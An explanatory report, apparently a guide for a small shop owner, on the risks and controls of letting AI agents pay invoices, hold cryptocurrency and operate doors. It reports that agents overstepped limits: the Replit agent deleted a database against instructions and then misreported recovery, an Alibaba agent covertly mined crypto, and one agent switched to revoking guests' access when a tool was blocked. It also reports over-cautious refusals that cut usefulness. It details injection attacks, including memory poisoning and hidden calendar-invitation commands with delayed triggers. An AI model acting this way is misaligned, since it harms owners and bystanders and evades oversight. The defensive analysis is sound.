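| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 1.5% (−1.5 points) | 12.1% (+1.7 points) |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.7% | 77.3% (−4.3 points) | 48.5% (+1.3 points) |

The warning worked well on two models but seems to have made the third more vulnerable, so the owner would need to test it on the model the shop uses. Marking the notes helped all three. The small gains in usefulness may be due to chance, because the benchmark has only 12 kinds of legitimate task. Both measures worked mainly by making the agent less likely to save the malicious instruction to memory, and they did little once it was saved.

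Asking agents to clean up their own memory was even less effective. Xu and colleagues told the agents they could inspect and delete suspicious entries, and none deleted anything. On another system, a scanner for known attack patterns detected none of the 89 malicious files.

A more dependable check would keep certain facts out of the agent's control. The shop could store bank details only in the checker's list and require the owner to approve any new standing instruction before the agent saves it. Xu and colleagues recommend such controls but did not test them. The owner would have to spend some time reading each instruction.

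### Training the model

Training can also make a model less likely to follow injected instructions. Patlan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on examples of false-memory attacks. The attacks' success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model became slightly better at its ordinary tasks. However, they tested it only on single-step tasks, such as one transfer. Paying an invoice usually takes several steps, and the agent could encounter malicious text at each one.

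Most shop owners cannot train a model to resist manipulation, so they depend on its maker's training and on the safeguards the maker adds around the model. Anthropic reported that its safeguards cut the rate of successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser from 8.0% to 1.4%, against an attacker that adapted its methods. An owner comparing products should ask whether a published rate describes the model alone or the model with its safeguards, and whether the shop's version includes the same safeguards.

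A more cautious model may also interrupt legitimate work. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GLM-5 often asked for confirmation before sending information to an unfamiliar address. This blocked some attacks but reduced the model's score on ordinary tasks. If the shop's agent did the same, the owner would have to answer more questions and would save less time.

Resisting injected text does not protect an agent when an attacker gains direct access to its controls, as happened when someone stole cryptocurrency from an agent called aixbt.

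## Giving an agent custody of assets

On 18 March 2025, someone stole about 55 ether, a cryptocurrency, from aixbt, an AI agent that posts commentary on crypto markets. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reported the theft the same day and valued the coins at about $100,000. The agent's maintainer said a hacker had got into its control dashboard and queued two malicious replies, which led the agent to send the coins. The maintainer denied that anyone had tricked the AI itself.

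The agent gave a different account in its own posts. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* quotes one post in which it said it "got baited" into sending 55.5 ether, and notes that it also gave the total loss as only 30. The posts are weak evidence because they contradict each other on the amount. The maintainer was better placed to know what happened but had a reason to defend the product, and nobody had published a detailed technical analysis. Whichever account is right, nothing outside the agent's controls seems to have been able to refuse the payment.

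The shop's owner would take a similar risk by giving an agent the private key to the $50,000 stablecoin reserve. Besides making correct payments, a custodian has to look after the asset for as long as it holds it.

### What a custodian has to do

A custodian must keep the client's assets apart from its own, record them, move them only on valid instructions and return them when the client asks. It must also check its records against what it actually holds. The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, passed in 2023, imposes most of these duties on firms that hold cryptocurrency for clients. It also makes the firms liable for losses attributable to them, up to the coins' market value.

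Software can do much of the daily work, but each duty leaves something for a person or firm.

| Duty | What software can do | What a person or firm must do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep assets separate | Hold the client's coins at their own address | Make sure the client still owns them if the custodian goes bankrupt |
| Record them | Log every movement | Answer for the accounts |
| Reconcile the records | Compare the log with the blockchain every hour | Explain any difference and make it good |
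| Follow only valid instructions | Check signatures and limits | Deal with doubtful cases, such as a client who may be acting under threat |
| Return the assets | Send the coins after a valid request | Compensate the client if the coins are gone |

Brown's *AI and trusteeship* makes a similar distinction for English trusts, in which a trustee holds property for someone else's benefit. AI can keep records and monitor investments, but the trustee remains accountable and has to make the decisions that require judgement. Selling property can involve such a decision. Trustees must normally get the best price, but in *Buttle v Saunders* (1950) the court accepted that they could sometimes reasonably refuse a higher offer, for instance because the bidder might not have the money to complete the purchase.

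Brown thinks AI can't make this kind of judgement. That seems too strong, since an agent with the bidder's accounts could notice the same problem. The point about accountability is harder to answer, because even a better model would have no money to compensate anyone.

### Whether an AI system can be a trustee

An AI system almost certainly cannot be a trustee in Texas, although the relevant law does not mention AI. The Texas *Property Code* requires a trustee to have the legal capacity to take, hold and transfer the trust property. The state's definition of a person covers individuals, companies, governments and "any other legal or commercial entity", and a computer program is none of these. Naming a program as trustee would not necessarily invalidate the trust, because a court can appoint a trustee if the trust document names nobody who can serve. That trustee is accountable to the beneficiary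 for the property and any profit from it.

Lawyers elsewhere reach the same conclusion. Hull & Hull's *Robo-Executor* (2026) explains that AI cannot administer an estate in Ontario, where "person" legally includes corporations but not AI systems. According to McGuireWoods' *Legacy Planning Once Removed Ep48*, most US states allow only individuals and certain entities, such as banks and trust companies, to be trustees. In England, trustees may delegate some functions to agents and custodians, but Brown points out that the law assumes these agents and custodians are legal persons too.

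Some scholars think the law could change. Brown discusses a proposal by Anselmo Reyes, who expects AI to become an acceptable trustee for many trusts, costing less than a human one and assisted by human "protectors". Bayern (2016) argues that, even under present law, a limited liability company can serve as a legal "container" for a program, which could then in effect buy property, sue and be sued. But the company would own the property and be liable for the losses, so a client could recover no more than the company had. It might also fail to qualify as a trustee in states that require a bank or trust company.

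Regulated custody is just as restricted. Under the EU regulation, a firm needs authorisation to hold cryptocurrency for clients, and only a legal person or similar undertaking can obtain it. A bank or other authorised firm can use an AI agent for the work, but the agent cannot hold the authorisation. These rules do not prevent the shop's owner from using software to look after the shop's own coins. An owner who also held customers' coins as a business would probably need authorisation, whatever software they used.

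### Lobstar Wilde and the missing balance

A gap in an agent's records led to the Lobstar Wilde transfer on 22 February 2026, though keeping records may look like the easiest duty to automate. The agent's owner, the engineer Nick Pash, gave a detailed account in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash.

Pash had given the agent its own social media account and a wallet holding $50,000. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name and sent it 5% of the supply. The agent began routinely buying a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and sending them to people who asked it for money.

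The agent's session crashed because a tool call's name exceeded 200 characters. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. This restored its habits, but not the fact that it already owned about 52 million tokens, because it had never saved a record of them to a file. The user with the story about an uncle's tetanus then asked for 4 solana, about $320. The agent bought about $300 worth of tokens, checked its balance only afterwards, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent all of it.

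Published figures for the loss range from $40,000 to $450,000, partly because they measure different things.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About $450,000 | Pash | Approximate market value |
| $441,788 | The transaction record that the agent posted | Market value when the agent sent the tokens |
| About $250,000 | The agent's own joke about giving away "a quarter million dollars" | Unclear |
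| About $40,000 | Blockchain data | What the recipient made by selling the tokens |

ForkLog (2026), a cryptocurrency news site, used the $250,000 figure given earlier. *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile* (Godbole, 2026) includes prices that support the higher figure. The token stood at $0.01099 after rising 32% in 24 hours, so it was worth about $0.0083 the day before. At that price, the 53 million tokens the article reports were worth about $441,000.

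With so few buyers, the recipient got only about 9% of that. Pash might have raised more by selling slowly, but $40,000 is probably closer to the real loss. The agent did not lose everything, and by the end of the day its wallet held more than $300,000, thanks to trading fees that the publicity brought in. This led some people on X to suspect a stunt. The transfer is recorded on a public blockchain, but the explanation for it depends largely on Pash's word.

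If the explanation is right, a simple program could have prevented the mistake by reading the balance before and after the purchase and allowing the agent to send only the difference. A limit of $500 per transfer would also have stopped it.

Custody covers data as well. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent then said, wrongly, that the data could not be restored.

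The shop's agent might have access to order histories, delivery records and customers' addresses. The owner can let it add records but not delete them, and keep a daily copy under a credential the agent does not have. This works well for data, but a backup of a cryptocurrency wallet restores only the key, not coins that have already been spent.

### Does cryptocurrency create new kinds of harm?

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that an agent with cryptocurrency can cause kinds of harm that an agent with a bank account cannot. Banks can block payments, freeze accounts and identify customers, but on most blockchains nobody can normally stop or reverse a transfer, and addresses do not carry names. Blockchains also run smart contracts, programs that can hold coins and pay them out automatically.

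Their main example is an agent whose operator tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent publishes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. Marino and Juels group the resulting harms under three names:

- **Autonomy:** nobody can delete the contract, so it may go on taking victims' money after the agent has stopped.
- **Anonymity:** investigators may be unable to trace the contract to the agent or its operator.
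- **Automaticity:** the agent can use another contract to hire accomplices, who do not need to trust it because the contract guarantees payment.

An agent may not need its operator to give it a wallet. Marino and Juels cite researchers at Alibaba who found that an agent had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Gong points out that software can transact from a blockchain address without the identity checks or account opening that traditional finance requires.

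The argument is weaker for stablecoins, because some issuers can freeze tokens at a particular address. Marino and Juels accept this, and they also accept that exchanges can identify people who convert coins into ordinary money. But a freeze works only if the issuer acts before the thief swaps the stablecoins for something like ether, which no issuer can freeze. That swap can take minutes, while the shop's owner might not notice the theft until Monday. Thieves can also choose exchanges with lax identity checks or use mixers, services that hide where coins came from. A freeze is still worth requesting, but the owner should not count on it when deciding how much to put at risk.

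An operator can stop most agents from making further decisions by turning off their servers. This does not recover coins, disable a contract already on the blockchain or stop a thief who has copied the key. Marino and Juels also describe projects that run agents on decentralised networks, where there may be no single server to turn off. The shop's agent would not have this problem because it would run on an ordinary server or a software company's service.

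Marino and Juels also consider the objection that these are familiar cryptocurrency crimes, only committed by software. They reply that agents can work at a much larger scale, make unexpected errors and pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them. An agent's involvement makes little difference to the shop's owner, who would lose the same $50,000 to a human thief. It matters more to strangers who lose money to a contract that an agent published, because they may have nobody to sue.

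So far there is little evidence of harm on that scale. The pyramid scheme is hypothetical, and both Lobstar Wilde and aixbt had operators whom people could contact. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Juels co-edited, also warns of "unstoppable autonomous agents", but it treats which threats are realistic as an open research question.

### Dividing control of a private key

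A blockchain carries out any transaction signed with the right private key, without checking who used the key or why. An agent that holds the key to the shop's reserve therefore controls all $50,000, even if its instructions allow it to spend only $100.

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* notes that a private key, unlike an ordinary credential, has no issuer who can revoke it. If the owner suspects that someone has copied the only key to the reserve, the owner has to move the coins to a new address before the thief takes them.

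There are several ways to avoid depending on one key.

| Method | How it divides control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-signature wallet | The blockchain requires signatures from several keys, such as two out of three | All the signers may approve the same false request |
| Threshold signing | Several devices each hold part of a key and produce one signature together, without ever assembling the key | The blockchain shows only one signature, so the signers must keep their own record of who took part |
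| Smart account | A program on the blockchain holds the coins and enforces rules on amounts and recipients | A bug in the program may put all the coins at risk |
| Session key | An additional key works for a short time and a narrow purpose | A thief may use up its limit before it expires |
| Secure hardware | A protected chip stores the key and signs only what an approved program sends it | The chip will sign a wrong payment if the program accepts it |

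These methods work well together. A smart account can require two signatures for large payments and accept a session key for small ones, while secure hardware protects each key from copying. Allen and colleagues explain that trusted hardware can certify which program produced a result, and a trusted system can confirm where its data came from, but not that the data is true. The hardware will therefore sign a payment for a false invoice if it matches a false order.

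Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025 even though its wallet required several signatures. Hackers had altered the web page where staff reviewed transfers, so the staff gave genuine signatures to what looked like a routine transfer. Having each signer check the amount and address on a separate device is therefore safer than having everyone rely on the same screen.

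### Two keys out of three

The shop's owner could put the reserve in a smart account that requires any two of three keys to move money. The owner keeps one key on a signing device at home and another on a similar device in a bank deposit box. The shop's accountant has the third. A burglar, hacker or dishonest accountant then can't do so alone.

Suppose, for illustration, that each key has a 5% chance of being compromised in a year, and that the three risks are independent. A thief needs at least two keys. If p is the chance of losing control of one key, the probability of theft is:

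3p²(1 − p) + p³

The first term covers the three ways a thief could get exactly two keys, and the second covers the theft of all three. With p at 0.05, the sum is 0.007125 + 0.000125, or 0.725%. The expected yearly loss from the $50,000 reserve is about $363, compared with $2,500 if a single key controlled it.

The owner also has to consider losing keys. If each of the three keys has a 5% chance of being lost or broken, requiring all three would make theft very unlikely but would often lock the owner out.

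| Keys required (illustrative) | Chance of theft | Chance of being locked out |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 5% | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| Three of three | 0.0125% | 14.3% |

The low figure for two of three depends on keeping the keys apart. If the owner stores two of them on one laptop for convenience, anyone who takes over the laptop can take the reserve. If the chance of that is 5%, the risk of theft is also 5%, nearly seven times the figure for separate keys, even though the account still requires two signatures. The owner would also be locked out if the laptop broke, because only one key would be left.

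A weakness that the devices share has a similar effect. If there were a 1% chance that a flaw in their shared wallet software exposed all three keys, the risk of theft would rise from 0.725% to about 1.7%. The owner can reduce this risk by using signing devices from different manufacturers.

The agent does not need any of the three main keys. It could not spend anything with one key alone, but its server is online all day and processes messages from strangers, so its key would probably be easier to steal than one in a deposit box. If the agent's key replaced the accountant's and had a 20% chance of compromise, the risk of theft would be about 2.2%, three times as high as before.

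### An allowance for daily use

Visiting the deposit box or calling the accountant is reasonable for a $6,000 emergency, but not for a $180 invoice. If one of the shop's suppliers accepts stablecoins, the owner can use two main keys to authorise an additional session key, the allowance key, for the agent's payments. It lasts seven days and can pay only listed addresses, up to $250 per calendar day and $1,000 in total.

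A payment would then work like this:

1. The supplier sends an invoice for $180, and the agent proposes a payment with the amount, the supplier's name and the invoice number.
2. A separate signing program compares the proposal with the order and takes the supplier's address from its own list. It signs the transaction with the allowance key, which stays in secure hardware and never reaches the language model.
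3. The smart account checks the signature, the expiry date, the address and the amount already spent that day.
4. The payment is within every limit, so the smart account sends 180 stablecoins to the supplier.
5. Another program, with read-only access, compares the new balance with the shop's records. If the network fee comes from elsewhere, the balance should be $49,820. If it is anything else, the program alerts the owner and the signing program stops.

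Suppose a false memory leads the agent to propose sending $6,000 to a new address. The signing program rejects the payment because the address is not on its list. If an attacker has taken over that program as well, the smart account still blocks the payment, because the allowance key cannot authorize that address or that amount. The payment can go ahead only if two holders of the main keys approve it. They should first confirm the address by phone, as they would a supplier's new bank details.

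Over the 60-hour weekend in the exposure formula, the agent could spend at most $1,000 of the reserve, instead of all $50,000. An outsider who stole the allowance key would get nothing without also controlling one of the listed addresses. The owner can replace the key at any time by signing with two main keys, without moving the rest of the reserve.

The smart account could also hold large payments for 24 hours and let any one of the main keys cancel them. This would give the owner some time to stop a payment, as a bank transfer often does. Urgent large payments would also be delayed, and the delay would help only if someone checked the pending transfers.

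The owner also has to plan for illness or death, because the duty to return assets continues when one person is unavailable. The accountant and whoever can open the deposit box could move the reserve together if they know that the account exists and how to use the devices. The owner should leave them written instructions and ask them to practise once a year with a $10 transfer.

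## Giving an AI system control of doors and entry to premises

An owner who lets an AI agent control entry can limit which doors it opens, for whom and for how long. But no lock can limit how much of the stockroom's $80,000 of goods a visitor carries away, the way the smart account can limit an agent to $1,000 of the shop's reserve. All the shop's figures are illustrative.

An AI agent may decide who enters a building, for example by sending a delivery driver a door code. AI may also run a machine that enters the building itself, as household robots and some delivery robots do. Such a machine brings in cameras, microphones and sometimes arms, so the owner needs to know who else can see through its cameras or control its movements.

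### From a request to an open door

When the owner types "let the courier into the stockroom", the model's tool request goes to the lock's controller, often through the lock maker's servers. Like a payment request, it carries a credential. The controller checks the credential and switches an electric current, which moves a bolt or releases a latch. If the owner speaks the instruction, software usually has to transcribe it first, which adds another chance of error.

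*UniFi Access MCP Server*, the documentation for a program that connects AI agents to one brand of door controller, describes two ways to log in. A simple key is best for listing devices and reading their status, while unlocking a door or managing visitors requires a separate login. An owner who wants the agent only to report on the door can provide only the key. The program also hides PIN codes from the agent by default.

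Tool descriptions can be unreliable. PolicyLayer's *access-control-tool*, an entry in a security company's catalogue, labels a tool for Rhombus door systems "Low Risk" and "read-only" but also lists remote unlocking among its functions. An owner can test the restriction on an agent's credential by asking the agent to unlock the door with it and confirming that the door stays locked.

Default settings need the same check. Home Assistant is a popular home-control program, and its page *Exposing entities to Assist* says that users must choose which devices the voice assistant can reach, so that nobody opens a lock or garage door by accident. Its *Best practices with Assist* adds that the assistant can reach nothing until the user allows it. But in a forum post, *Programmatically manage exposed entities for Assist/Ollama (WebSocket API)*, a user complains of more than 300 items exposed by default.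 The difference may come from the version or the set-up, and checking the list of exposed items takes only a few minutes.

Many home systems also ask for a PIN. In Homey's *Enable PIN Protected Devices for Google Assistant*, Google asks for a four-digit code before acting on a spoken request to unlock the front door. According to documentation quoted in *Nabu Casa Alexa secure entities*, another forum thread, a PIN is needed to open a door but not to lock it. This protects against burglars but doesn't stop someone from locking the owner out.

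Requiring a PIN for voice unlocking matters because the person giving the command may be outside. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, covers an attack that injects voice commands through physical barriers. A stranger using it would still need to know the PIN, which they might have overheard.

*A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026) proposes that actions should need stronger confirmation the more closely they affect physical safety or privacy. Its scale runs from ordinary questions, through lighting and camera analysis, to door locks. A household might reasonably let an agent dim the lights without asking but require a PIN for the front door.

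### What the makers offer

Genea, which sells access-control systems for workplaces, released a connection for AI agents in September 2026. Help Net Security's *Genea brings AI agents to access control with role-based permissions* reports the company's claims about how it works. The connection is off until an administrator enables it for both the account and the user's role. It then uses that user's existing permissions and checks them on every request. Before a high-impact action, it shows what the action will affect and waits for confirmation.

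The announcement gives deleting a user and revoking someone's access as examples of high-impact actions. Elsewhere, it describes unlocking the loading dock as something that now takes a one-sentence request. A buyer should ask whether that request also requires confirmation. Inherited permissions can also be too broad, because an agent working for an administrator with access to every door has the same access. Setting up a separate user for the agent, with access to one door, would follow the principle of least privilege much better.

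Brivo (2026) has announced an interface that lets AI tools connect its doors and cameras to other business software. Security Today (2026) reports that a gym chain uses it to open doors based on members' payment status. This saves staff time, but a billing error can lock out a paying member.

Other software is used to screen door alarms. One maker claims that its product compares each alarm with video and clears more than 95% of them without a person. Most door alarms are probably false, so this could save guards a lot of work. But the figure does not show how many of the cleared alarms were real intrusions. If the software cleared 9,500 of a site's 10,000 alarms and one in a thousand of the cleared alarms was real, nine or ten intrusions would pass without a guard checking them.

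For homes, Amazon offers Alexa+ Greetings, which it says can work out who is at a Ring doorbell, find out what they need and answer them. The feature does not unlock the door, but what it says can still help a burglar. Ring warns that the assistant may share the owner's instructions with relevant visitors, so those instructions should never include a door code or mention that the owner is away.

### The calendar invitation

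In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed that an outsider could operate equipment in a home by sending its owner a calendar invitation. They targeted Google's assistant Gemini and attacked only their own accounts and devices.

The attacker hid instructions in the invitation's title. When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant read the title along with the rest of the calendar. Google had designed the assistant so that the part that read the calendar could not directly start the part that controlled the home. The attacker got round this by writing the instructions to take effect only after the user made an ordinary reply, such as thanking the assistant. The assistant then opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights.

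The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks in all, including some that stole emails or streamed video of the user. They rated each attack by combining its likelihood with its worst effect on money, safety, privacy or daily life.

| Action | Rating without defences | Estimated rating with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Opening windows | Critical | Medium |
| Switching on the boiler | High | Low |
| Turning lights on or off | High | Low |

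The researchers rated the windows critical because of the loss of privacy, since someone could photograph the user through an open window. They rated the danger of a break-in severe, one step lower. They put 73% of the threats at high or above, although their list gives ten out of 14, or 71%. The ratings with defences are also estimates, because the team judged how much harder an attack would become and did not repeat the attacks against a protected assistant.

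The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google called the techniques theoretical, although the researchers had filmed them working, but it gave the problem high priority. It said that before the work became public, it had added more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and software that detects planted instructions.

Nobody opened a lock in these tests. Google's list of devices for an early Gemini extension did not mention locks, gates or cameras, according to T3's *Google upgrades Gemini app with more natural smart home controls*. But Nassi and colleagues list locks among the devices the assistant's home tools could control, and 9to5Google gives a later example of a Gemini command that locks the front door. An attack on an unlocking tool would probably work in much the same way if the tool required no PIN or confirmation.

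### Permission that expires

One defence is to require a short-lived permission for each command, instead of giving the agent standing power over a device. In *HearthNet*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) built a home system that works this way. Each permission specifies the device, the action, the allowed settings and the expiry time. It also records the state of the home at approval, so a command based on outdated information fails. At the shop, this would stop an agent from opening the door for a delivery that the supplier had cancelled an hour earlier.

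The system refused all five commands with expired or invalid permissions and all five based on outdated information, and it did not wrongly refuse any commands. These checks compare recorded values, so their results should vary much less than a language model's, for which five trials would be very few. The devices included lights, speakers, a camera and a television, but no locks.

The researchers designed for agents that might crash, but assumed that nobody would hijack them. A language model issues the permissions, so a manipulated model could issue a valid permission for the wrong person. For a door, a separate program should issue the permission after checking an order or visitor list that the agent cannot edit.

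### Letting a robot in

The American company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, at the end of October 2025. It is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and costs $20,000, or $499 a month. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, NEO can do only basic chores on its own. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that it probably can't handle tasks that take more than about 30 seconds.

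For harder work, a 1X employee operates the robot remotely, seeing through its cameras and hearing through its microphones, so an owner who lets the robot in may also be letting in a stranger. The company promises that the owner will have to schedule each session and let the operator in by voice or phone, and that lights on the robot's head will change colour while a person is in control. It also promises that software will blur people in the picture and that the owner can mark rooms the robot may not enter.

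SMARTmania points out that blurring a face leaves the letters on the table visible. A robot barred from the bathroom also cannot clean it. The owner can operate the robot from anywhere with a phone and a virtual-reality headset, so someone who stole the owner's login might be able to walk the robot through the house.

BGR lists opening doors among the few things NEO can do by itself. A good lock gives little protection if a robot inside can open the door to whoever is waiting, so an owner should include outside doors in the robot's forbidden areas if the product allows it. Loss of privacy is a more immediate risk than theft, since the robot would be bad at stealing for now. In an early press trial, it took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge, even with a person controlling it.

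BGR mentions hacking as a worry but reports no case involving NEO. Simpler machines have already proved vulnerable. In May 2024, hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities and shouted abuse at the owners through the speakers. In September 2025, security researchers published a Bluetooth flaw that let someone nearby take control of several models made by Unitree, a Chinese robot company. These cases show that takeovers are possible, but there are too few household humanoids to estimate how often it would happen to them.

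A delivery robot needs much less access because it can leave a parcel at an outer door without entering the rooms where people live or work.

### Admitting the wrong person, locking out the right one

A door system may grant access when it should not, or deny it to someone who urgently needs it, such as a hospital nurse. Making one failure rarer often makes the other more common. Vennavaram's *The growing safety responsibility behind digital locks* describes both failures from the viewpoint of a company that tests such systems. One flaw in a connected system can also affect many doors at once, whereas a lost metal key usually affects only a few.

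Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PromptShield Home*, measured a similar trade-off in a small experiment. They filmed 17 household scenes and asked whether a smart-home system should act in each. In 14 it should not, because the apparent command came from, for example, a television or a conversation between two people. In the other three, including one of a real fall, it should.

| System | Acted when it should not have | Acted when it should have |
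|---|---|---|
| Simple detectors | 14 of 14 | 3 of 3 |
| AI model, video only | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |
| AI model, video and a speech transcript | 4 of 14 | 0 of 3 |
| Several AI models, with one settling disagreements | 1 of 14 | 1 of 3 |

The simple detectors react to a keyword or a body position. The researchers worked out how these detectors would respond but did not run them, so real ones might behave less uniformly. They did test nine arrangements of AI models, and all nine missed the fall. A program that never acted would have been right in 82% of the scenes, so a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of a system that controls doors.

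These results don't establish an error rate for real homes. A model that made no unsafe moves in 14 scenes could still make one in up to about 19% of scenes, and three genuine requests are too few to measure usefulness. The models tested were also modest, and stronger ones might do better. The experiment does show that a cautious system can score well on safety while ignoring almost everyone who needs it.

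Blocking a dangerous tool can also lead an agent to make the opposite error. *SafeMCP* (2026) describes a simulated task in which a user wanted a smart lock to admit all the guests invited to a party. When the tool for granting access was blocked, the agent turned to the tool for revoking access, which would have shut out three guests. An owner who bars an agent from adding visitors should therefore also bar it from removing them.

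AI systems also make errors through ordinary incompetence. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) uses the hardest category of an existing test, commands involving several devices at once, because the best model in the original study succeeded on only 38% of them. Newer models may well do better. But the paper's live trial used a controlled set-up with a mix of real and fake devices, so it cannot show how an agent would manage a family's front door for a year.

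Sometimes the danger comes from the person instructing the agent, even when the agent works correctly. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a smart-home agent that can unlock doors. The harmful requests in the test include using access kept after a break-up to harass a former partner, and a landlord using the controls to pressure tenants over rent. Such requests pass the permission check because the credential is genuine. Residents need to be able to see who has access to their home and revoke it for anyone who has moved out.

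### When the power fails

When an electric lock loses power, it unlocks if it is fail-safe and stays locked if it is fail-secure. The "safe" in "fail-safe" refers to the safety of the people inside, not of the property.

| Lock | What happens without power | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe, such as a magnet that holds the door closed | Anyone can open the door | A thief may get in by cutting the power |
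| Fail-secure, with a mechanical handle inside | The door stays locked from outside, but people inside can leave | Someone outside needs a key |
| Fail-secure, without a mechanical handle inside | Nobody can open the door normally | People may be trapped |

The last arrangement is unacceptable wherever a person might be inside. The middle one suits most stockrooms, because during a power cut it keeps thieves out and still lets people leave.

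Fire exits must not depend on the agent. Building rules vary from place to place, but they generally require that people can leave without a key, a code or special knowledge. American model codes allow magnetic locks on some exit doors if, among other conditions, a button beside the door cuts power to the magnet without relying on other electronics.

Putting an AI agent in control of that exit would add several ways for it to fail, including a crashed server, a lost internet connection and a mistaken refusal to unlock the door. The agent would also be slow. In the demonstration by Zhan and colleagues, a household command typically took eight seconds to complete, mostly because of the language models' processing time. That delay is acceptable for dimming the lights but not for letting a crowd out through a locked door. An agent may report that a fire door is open, but it should have no tool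 that can lock it.

The owner should ask a locksmith and, where necessary, the local fire authority to check the doors before connecting any of them to an agent. A useful test is to switch off the agent, then the internet, then the lock's power, and try to walk out after each.

### The shop's stockroom

Nobody seems to have published reliable figures on how often agents in daily use open doors to the wrong people, so the shop's owner should plan for occasional mistakes and limit the harm each one can do.

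The stockroom receives 20 deliveries a week. At present every driver uses the same permanent code, which works for all 168 hours of the week. The owner could have a separate program issue a new code for each delivery, valid for 15 minutes at one door. Twenty codes then work for a total of:

20 × 15 minutes = 300 minutes = 5 hours

That is about 3% of the week. A code that someone copies from a driver's phone on Tuesday is useless on Saturday night. But the risk of theft does not necessarily fall by 97%, because a dishonest driver comes during the 15 minutes when the code works.

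Short-lived codes are also harder to guess. Motorola Solutions' *Apartment access control* recommends PIN codes for temporary visitors but warns that people can easily share or guess them. A thief who tried ten four-digit codes a minute on a keypad with no limit on attempts would find a permanent code in under 17 hours, but would have only a 1.5% chance of guessing a code that works only for one 15-minute delivery. If the keypad locks after five wrong attempts, that chance falls to 0.05% per delivery.

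Drivers are often late, and a strict 15-minute window would lock some of them out. Extending every window to an hour would let most late drivers in but raise the total from 5 hours to 20. A better solution is to start the 15 minutes when the driver rings the bell. The program would still issue a code only for a delivery expected that day.

A code limits when someone can unlock the door, but the door can still be left open afterwards. The maker of the alarm software mentioned earlier claims that doors with electronic access control are physically unsecured for an average of 14.5 hours a week, nearly three times as long as the shop's codes would work. The stockroom door needs a spring to close it and a sensor that alerts the owner if it stays open for more than five minutes.

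The owner can also limit what a driver can reach. If the code opens only a small receiving area, with a second locked door between it and the main stock, letting someone in by mistake exposes only that day's deliveries. If the area never holds more than $2,000 of goods, the owner could lose that amount instead of $80,000, provided the inner door holds. Like the separate account holding $3,000, this limit does not depend on the agent's judgement.

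The agent itself needs only one power, to request a delivery code for the outer door. It should not be able to unlock a door directly, create a permanent code, add or remove users, or switch off an alarm. The owner would add a few rules:

- **Cameras** cover the outer door and the receiving area, and the agent cannot turn them off. The owner tells staff and drivers about them, keeps recordings for a fixed period such as 30 days, and puts none where staff rest or change.
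- **The lock's own log** records every opening and the code used, and the agent cannot edit it.
- **A mechanical key** opens the door from outside if the battery, internet connection or agent fails. The owner and one employee each keep a copy, away from the shop.
- **Unusual requests** go to a person, who checks them by calling a phone number already on file. These include a delivery at night, an unfamiliar courier, a longer visit or access to the inner door.

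The camera rules protect people who had no say in the arrangement. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites field studies of smart homes in non-Western countries, where the main privacy harms affected family members, guests and especially domestic workers. It adds that most safety tests for agents look at harm to the user, not to these bystanders. A shop assistant who spends all day in front of the owner's camera is in a similar position. An agent that only issues codes does not need to watch the video.

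Many lock systems already keep a suitable log. Genea's *Cloud-Based Access Control Security* advertises detailed records that users can export, and Droid Life's *Google Home and Gemini for Home Get Big Updates and Improvements* reports that Google's app shows the history of one household lock. Each week, the owner can compare the log with the delivery notes. If there were 20 deliveries, the log should show 20 uses of a code, and any extra use needs an explanation.

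The second check matters most when a request sounds urgent. A caller may tell the agent that the code has failed and a driver is waiting in the rain with frozen goods. The caller may be telling the truth or trying to trick the agent into issuing a new code. The owner can phone the supplier in a minute or two, and if nobody answers, the driver can leave the goods outside or come back later. A spoiled delivery, at the shop's average invoice of $278, would cost much less than letting a thief into the stockroom.

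## Approving, watching and stopping the agent

Referring unusual requests to a person works only while there are few of them. The shop's owner can phone a supplier about one odd delivery a week, but may soon stop reading invoices if every one needs approval. The owner therefore has to choose which payments to decide on personally.

### Setting an approval threshold

With the shop's approval threshold at $1,000, the owner decides on six of the 60 invoices each month, which account for $9,000 of the $24,000 total, or 37.5%. A lower threshold covers more of the value but takes more of the owner's time. For illustration, assume that ten of the smaller invoices are between $500 and $1,000 and total $7,000, 16 are between $200 and $500 and total $5,000, and the other 28 total $3,000. Each decision takes five minutes.

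| Owner approves invoices above (illustrative) | Decisions a month | Share of value covered | Owner's time | Average value of each added decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 6 | 37.5% | 30 minutes | $1,500 |
| $500 | 16 | 66.7% | 1 hour 20 minutes | $700 |
| $200 | 32 | 87.5% | 2 hours 40 minutes | $313 |
| $0 | 60 | 100% | 5 hours | $107 |

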